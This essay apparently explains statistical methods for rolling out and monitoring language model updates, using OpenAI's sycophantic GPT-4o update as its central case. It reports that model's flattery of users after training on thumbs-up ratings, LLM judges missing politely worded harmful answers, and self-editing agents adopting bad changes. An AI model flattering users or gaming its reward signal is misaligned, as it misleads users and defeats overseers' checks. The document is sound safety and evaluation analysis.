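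The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff try the model by hand, and ran both safety evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy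 for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to act on good figures or on a few people's unease. It followed the figures, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed clearly that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid new faults. If traffic moved back evenly, the faulty version still handled half a day's worth of conversations after the decision to withdraw it.

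A slower rollout would have limited exposure. Under Uber's template of 1, 5, 20 and 50%, the new version would have handled about three quarters of one day's traffic between Thursday and Sunday, compared with more than two days' worth under OpenAI's schedule. But the small A/B test had not revealed the problem, and with fewer users, the feedback that did reveal it might have arrived later.

### Why no correction for repeated looks would have helped

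Corrections for repeated looks reduce false alarms. OpenAI's mistake was a missed harm, and a stricter threshold makes those more likely.

Suppose the chatbot company monitors the share of conversations that receive a thumbs-down. A sycophantic update pleases people, so the share falls from 20 per 1,000 under the old version to 19 per 1,000. The expected z for harm on the four days of the ramp is −0.5, −1.2, −2.6 and −4.4, so collecting more data makes the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that the update is harmless. With an uncorrected threshold of 1.645, the team has less than a 2% chance of stopping the rollout at any point in the four days. With the corrected threshold of 2.19, the chance is about 0.4%.

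The test would correctly show that users give the update fewer bad ratings. A non-inferiority test on the same measure would also pass the update, and so would Spotify's rule for releasing a change if none of the guardrail metrics covered sycophancy.

User ratings were an especially weak check in this case because OpenAI had also used them in training. A model that learns to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well in an A/B test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or merely more agreeable.

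The sample size was probably not the obstacle. If graders had judged 5% of the old version's answers and 10% of the new version's to be sycophantic, a test at the 5% level with about 500 graded answers from each version would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference before any user saw the update. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

### Blocking a launch on expert judgement

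A new evaluation catches only problems that someone has thought of, so OpenAI also committed to treating behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. This applies even if the evidence comes from proxy measurements or qualitative signals and the A/B tests look good. In some cases it also plans an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it. Volunteers are not a random sample, so their ratings cannot replace an A/B test, but they may notice things that nobody has thought to measure.

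Somebody nearly always dislikes a new version, so few updates will launch if a single complaint can block them. But if managers can weigh complaints as they please, they will be tempted to discount them when the figures are good. A team can avoid both problems by setting a rule in advance for when complaints block a launch, as it would for the z-statistic.

Suppose ten testers independently compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Each has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless update and a 40% chance of flagging a harmful one. These rates are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past releases.

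| Complaints needed to block the launch | Harmless updates blocked | Harmful updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 95% |
| 3 | 1% | 83% |

Two complaints would be a reasonable threshold here. If testers talk to each other before complaining, they are no longer independent, and the error rates would be worse than those in the table. OpenAI's commitment does not include such a threshold, so it depends on the people who apply it.

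### Scarce labels and unreliable judges

The filter in the chatbot example checks every conversation at almost no cost. But many language model faults, such as a wrong medical answer or a subtly manipulative reply, take a person to recognise. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need more than 60,000 hours to read the 760,000 conversations in each group of the ramp. Companies therefore often use a second language model as a judge, and its mistakes affect the test in two ways.

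Random mistakes by the judge make an increase in harm harder to detect. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations and also flags 5 in every 1,000 harmless ones. If an update raises the true rate of harmful conversations from 2 to 2.5 per 1,000, the flagged rate rises only from about 6.6 to 7.0 per 1,000.

| Look | Expected z with a perfect judge | Expected z with this judge |
|---|---|---|
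| Day 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Day 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Day 3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Day 4 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

The team would need about five times as many conversations for the same power. That is expensive, but the test still works.

More data can't help if the judge detects harmful answers at different rates in the two versions. Suppose the new version's harmful answers are worded more politely, so the judge catches 64% of them instead of 80%. If the true rate of harmful conversations rises from 2 to 2.5 per 1,000, the judge finds 1.6 per 1,000 under both versions, and the data show no increase.

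Lonkar simulated this kind of bias for agents that propose changes to themselves. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidate changes, each equally likely to be good or bad. On a scale where the new and old versions' scores can differ by at most 1, the bad changes lowered performance by 0.10, but the judge overrated them by 0.25. They therefore appeared to improve performance by 0.15, well above the required 0.05. A rule that relied on the judge's scores accepted at least one bad change in 2,997 campaigns, which is about the number expected to contain a bad change. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference.

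Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample with both the judge and a trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, and subtracting the largest plausible bias from the judge's result. This correction has to be repeated for every candidate, because each change may affect the judge differently. In a simple simulation, no campaign accepted a bad change with the correction in place. However, the rule accepted only 66% of the good changes with 5,000 cases in each sample, and needed 20,000 to accept them all. Lonkar did not test the method on a real agent.

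### Choosing which answers to label

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to combine a judge with human labels. The method, SOLD, compares two versions of a model on the same pool of prompts. The change in accuracy is the share of prompts that only the new version answers correctly, minus the share that only the old version does. The developer wants to know whether accuracy has improved or worsened by more than a tolerance, or stayed within it.

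People label one prompt at a time, and each label gives an estimate of the change:

estimate = μ + (Y − m)/r

Here μ is the judge's average prediction over the whole pool, and m is its prediction for the labelled prompt. Y is the true outcome for that prompt, which is 1 if only the new version was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 otherwise. r is how often the procedure draws this prompt compared with purely random drawing. The estimate is right on average even with a bad judge, because the labels correct the judge's errors.

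Four betting tests use these estimates, and each rejects its null hypothesis when its wealth reaches 40. The developer can stop labelling as soon as the tests select one of the answers. This threshold keeps the chance of a wrong decision to at most 5%, whenever labelling stops.

Choosing which prompts to label is the difficult part. Concentrating on those where the judge is uncertain can be a serious mistake in a betting test, although statisticians normally do this because it gives the most precise estimate from a fixed number of labels. Suppose that on half the prompts the judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version is right, and that it is very uncertain about the other half. The usual method would draw a prompt from the confident half about 0.3 times as often as random sampling would. If the judge were wrong about one of these prompts, dividing by 0.3 to correct for the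 lower rate would give an estimate of about −6, although the true change cannot be below −1.

A betting test has to keep every bet small so that such a label would not wipe out its wealth, even if the label never occurs. If prompts were instead drawn in proportion to how far each outcome could fall below the judge's prediction, the test could bet about six times as much. SOLD guarantees every prompt a minimum share of the draws, which grows with this possible shortfall.

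Zhou and colleagues tested SOLD in simulations and on existing datasets with known correct answers. In one replay, they used real updates of open language models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The table shows how many labels other methods needed, on average, for each label SOLD needed.

| Method of choosing prompts | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
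| At random, without a judge | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| At random, with the judge's predictions | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Mostly where the judge is unsure | 6.5 | 9.5 |

Most of the reduction in labels comes from using the judge's predictions at all. A team that finds SOLD too complicated could draw prompts at random, keep the correction, and still do nearly as well. In the hardest simulated case, SOLD needed 1,535 labels with the weakest judge and 518 with the best. The method that concentrates on uncertain prompts needed more labels as the judge became very accurate, because the judge was then confident about more prompts, and the method rarely drew those.

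The replays involved no users, so SOLD is better suited to checking a model before release or between stages than to monitoring live traffic. It was also designed for fairly large changes. The smallest tolerance in the replays was 2 percentage points, about 67 times the chatbot company's 0.3 per 1,000.

### One update after another

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may propose hundreds of changes in a single run. Even if each test is sound, errors accumulate over a long series of tests.

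Such agents usually keep a change if it raises the score on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a betting test. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and only problems that exactly one version solves count. Wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 each time the new version solves such a problem and by 0.5 each time the old version does. The agent adopts the change if wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version, plus nearly two more for each loss.

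ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen2.5 language models that edited their own prompts. In one experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Under the usual rule, they adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72–100% of which brought no improvement in a separate check, and the smallest model lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy. Under PACE, the models adopted fewer than one change per run and kept their accuracy.

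In another experiment, the models started with a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real gain. PACE adopted that change in every run and no others. When the gain was smaller, PACE captured 14 points on average, compared with 18 under the usual rule. All these results come from benchmarks, with three to five runs per setting.

PACE can miss modest gains because its stake is fixed. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the problems that count, so PACE will usually reject a change that wins 60% of them, even though it is a real improvement. A smaller stake would help, but it would slow decisions on large gains.

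PACE's guarantee also applies to each change separately. If an agent tries 200 useless changes at a 5% error rate, it may adopt up to ten of them on average. Lonkar instead divides a total error rate among all the changes an agent will ever propose. If the total is 5%, the first change gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%. In an ordinary z-test, the threshold would be about 1.9 for the first change and 3.4 for the tenth. ZayxShawn tested a different correction for multiple changes and rejected it because it sometimes missed the real improvement.

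The choice should depend on how much harm a mistaken adoption does. A useless edit to a prompt does little damage and can be replaced later, so a separate guarantee for each change is enough. If every adopted change goes out to users, the company should care about the total error across changes. Lonkar also requires fresh test cases for every candidate, while the agents in ZayxShawn's experiments reused the same 40 problems. PACE's guarantee does not fully cover this reuse, and ZayxShawn relies on the experiments to show that the reuse did no harm.

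Small losses can add up even when every test result is correct. Suppose the chatbot company releases ten updates, each of which raises the rate of flagged conversations by exactly the tolerance of 0.3 per 1,000. The rate rises from 2 to 5 per 1,000, although the company knowingly accepted every step. Lonkar avoids this by comparing the most important capabilities with a fixed reference version instead of the latest one. The developer may replace the reference only after a separate test against the old one, and the permitted losses from all replacements count towards a stated total.

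### Harm in small groups of users

An update can be good on average and still fail a particular group. The slices of users or tasks discussed earlier were fixed in advance, but people who probe a language model for weaknesses usually choose cases as they go. They try something, follow up on whatever looks bad, and often stop after 10 to 50 cases.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can still support a valid conclusion. The null hypothesis is that every group above a certain size, for example 5% of all requests, reaches a minimum score. If that is true, an auditor cannot expect to make money by betting on low scores, wherever the next case comes from. Suppose the minimum is 83% correct answers and the auditor bets that the true figure is 73%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the auditor's wealth by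 0.27/0.17, or about 1.6, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.88. Seven wrong answers in a row would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

They tested this on exam questions with simulated weaknesses in chemistry and on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. In 81 notes, the system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. When the auditor was given the weak group in the exam data at the start, it often needed only 15 to 25 cases.

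Auditors can also use the same framework to declare that a system has passed an audit, which is riskier. In the exam experiments, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness because they didn't look in the right place. A pass supports the claim that a system is sound only if the auditor would have found any weakness it had. OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o had the same limitation, and even a strong auditor would have needed a sycophancy score to bet on.

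### Changes after full release

The way people use a model also changes. OpenAI noted that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it had not focused on this use. A model that passed every test one year can therefore become harmful the next without any update. Without a control group, the team has to compare current results with a record of normal performance.

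In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) again combine a few human labels with a judge's predictions. At every step they take one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. They raise an alarm when the lower confidence limit for the average error rate since release exceeds the upper limit for the normal rate by more than a set tolerance.

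In the paper's test with a language model, harder questions arrived from step 200 onwards, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and about step 530 without it. The judge saved about 30 labels out of 530, but the alarm was still about 220 steps late. The test simulated the change with benchmark questions, and the default limit on the false alarm rate was 25%. The alarm would come even later with the chatbot company's 5% limit.

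Averaging over the whole time since release also makes the monitor slower as a model gets older. If the error rate jumps after 200 good steps and the average passes the limit 80 steps later, the same jump after 2,000 good steps would take 800 steps to detect. This delay is acceptable for a gradual decline that a company doesn't need to notice early. For a sudden decline, it is better to start a new average periodically and give each one a share of the error budget.

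Some monitors check individual answers instead of the model as a whole. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that stops an answer when a second model's safety score falls below a threshold. On benchmark data, this rule detected unsafe answers earlier than methods based on betting. It caught nearly all harmful answers when the second model was trained for the task, but fewer than 80% when the second model was a general-purpose one.

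When a monitor raises an alarm during a conversation, it should stop the model's answer but not the rollout. With a 5% false alarm rate and a million conversations a day, the monitor would interrupt about 50,000 harmless conversations every day. To decide whether to stop the rollout, the team can instead compare how often the alarm goes off under each version of the model.

Repeated checks can raise the risk of error even within a single task. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) consider systems that revise an answer until an automatic evaluator approves it. If a wrong answer has a 5% chance of approval in each round and the rounds are independent, the chance that one is approved within ten rounds is about 40%. Their rule compares each score with those of earlier wrong answers that also scored well, and releases the answer only after enough evidence has built up.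 They tested it on a benchmark of programming tasks.

### Agents that act outside the conversation

An agent may send emails, change records or make payments, and a rollback can't undo these actions, so the stages of a rollout have to limit more than the number of users. Lonkar also recommends restricting which tools a new version may use, how many times it may use them and how much it may spend. An agent that only summarises documents can have an ordinary canary release, but one that changes records should first run without real effects or ask a person to approve each action.

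Statistical tests are a poor safeguard when a model can take irreversible actions, such as making payments. Even a harm that only the new version causes takes five cases to reach significance, and five payments to the wrong person are already too many. For these actions, the team needs a stop condition that a single case triggers and, preferably, an approval step that prevents the first case.

If an agent modifies itself during the canary release, users no longer have the version that passed the earlier tests, and the data from before and after the change come from different systems. Lonkar would forbid such changes or treat each modified version as a new candidate.

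### Pauses and holds in 2026

In 2026, developers also halted models without a published statistical rule for doing so. OpenAI said in a July post that it had paused the internal deployment of a model designed for long tasks after incidents during its use, and had later restored it. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Anthropic put general releases on hold and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses new models for research on making AI systems more capable, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in an essay of 30 November.

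These decisions belong to different stages. The decisions to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and hold back general releases came before release. The public had no access to the new versions, so there were no users to divide into groups and no stopping boundary to cross. Waiting for more test results at this stage takes time but exposes no customers to the new version, which removes the main objection to another look.

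The paused internal deployment is closer to a stop within a rollout. A company's own staff are often the first to use a new model, and an agent working inside the company can do damage there, so the case for pausing first and analysing afterwards also applies to internal use.

A fixed wait, such as Anthropic's 14 days, is simple to follow and hard to dispute, but how much it can reveal depends on what happens during it. Suppose people use the model normally throughout and would notice every serious incident. By the rule of three, 14 days without an incident are still compatible with a rate of 3/14 incidents a day, or about one every five days. An incident that occurs once a month on average has only a 37% chance of appearing in that time. A wait can reveal frequent problems and give people time to examine the model, but 14 days without an incident are weak evidence that there are no rare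 problems.

### What OpenAI has published about its rollout rules

Uber, Netflix and Spotify have described their tests in enough detail for outsiders to calculate error rates. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gives the kinds of checks it used and the rollout dates, but not the size of the A/B test, the share of users at each stage, the schedule of looks, the thresholds or the permitted error rates. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how likely a harmful update was to pass, or whether the new process has lowered that chance.

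For this failure, a list of the measures would have been more useful than any of those numbers. OpenAI had already published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Anyone who compared it with a list of the launch evaluations could have seen that the evaluations didn't cover sycophancy.
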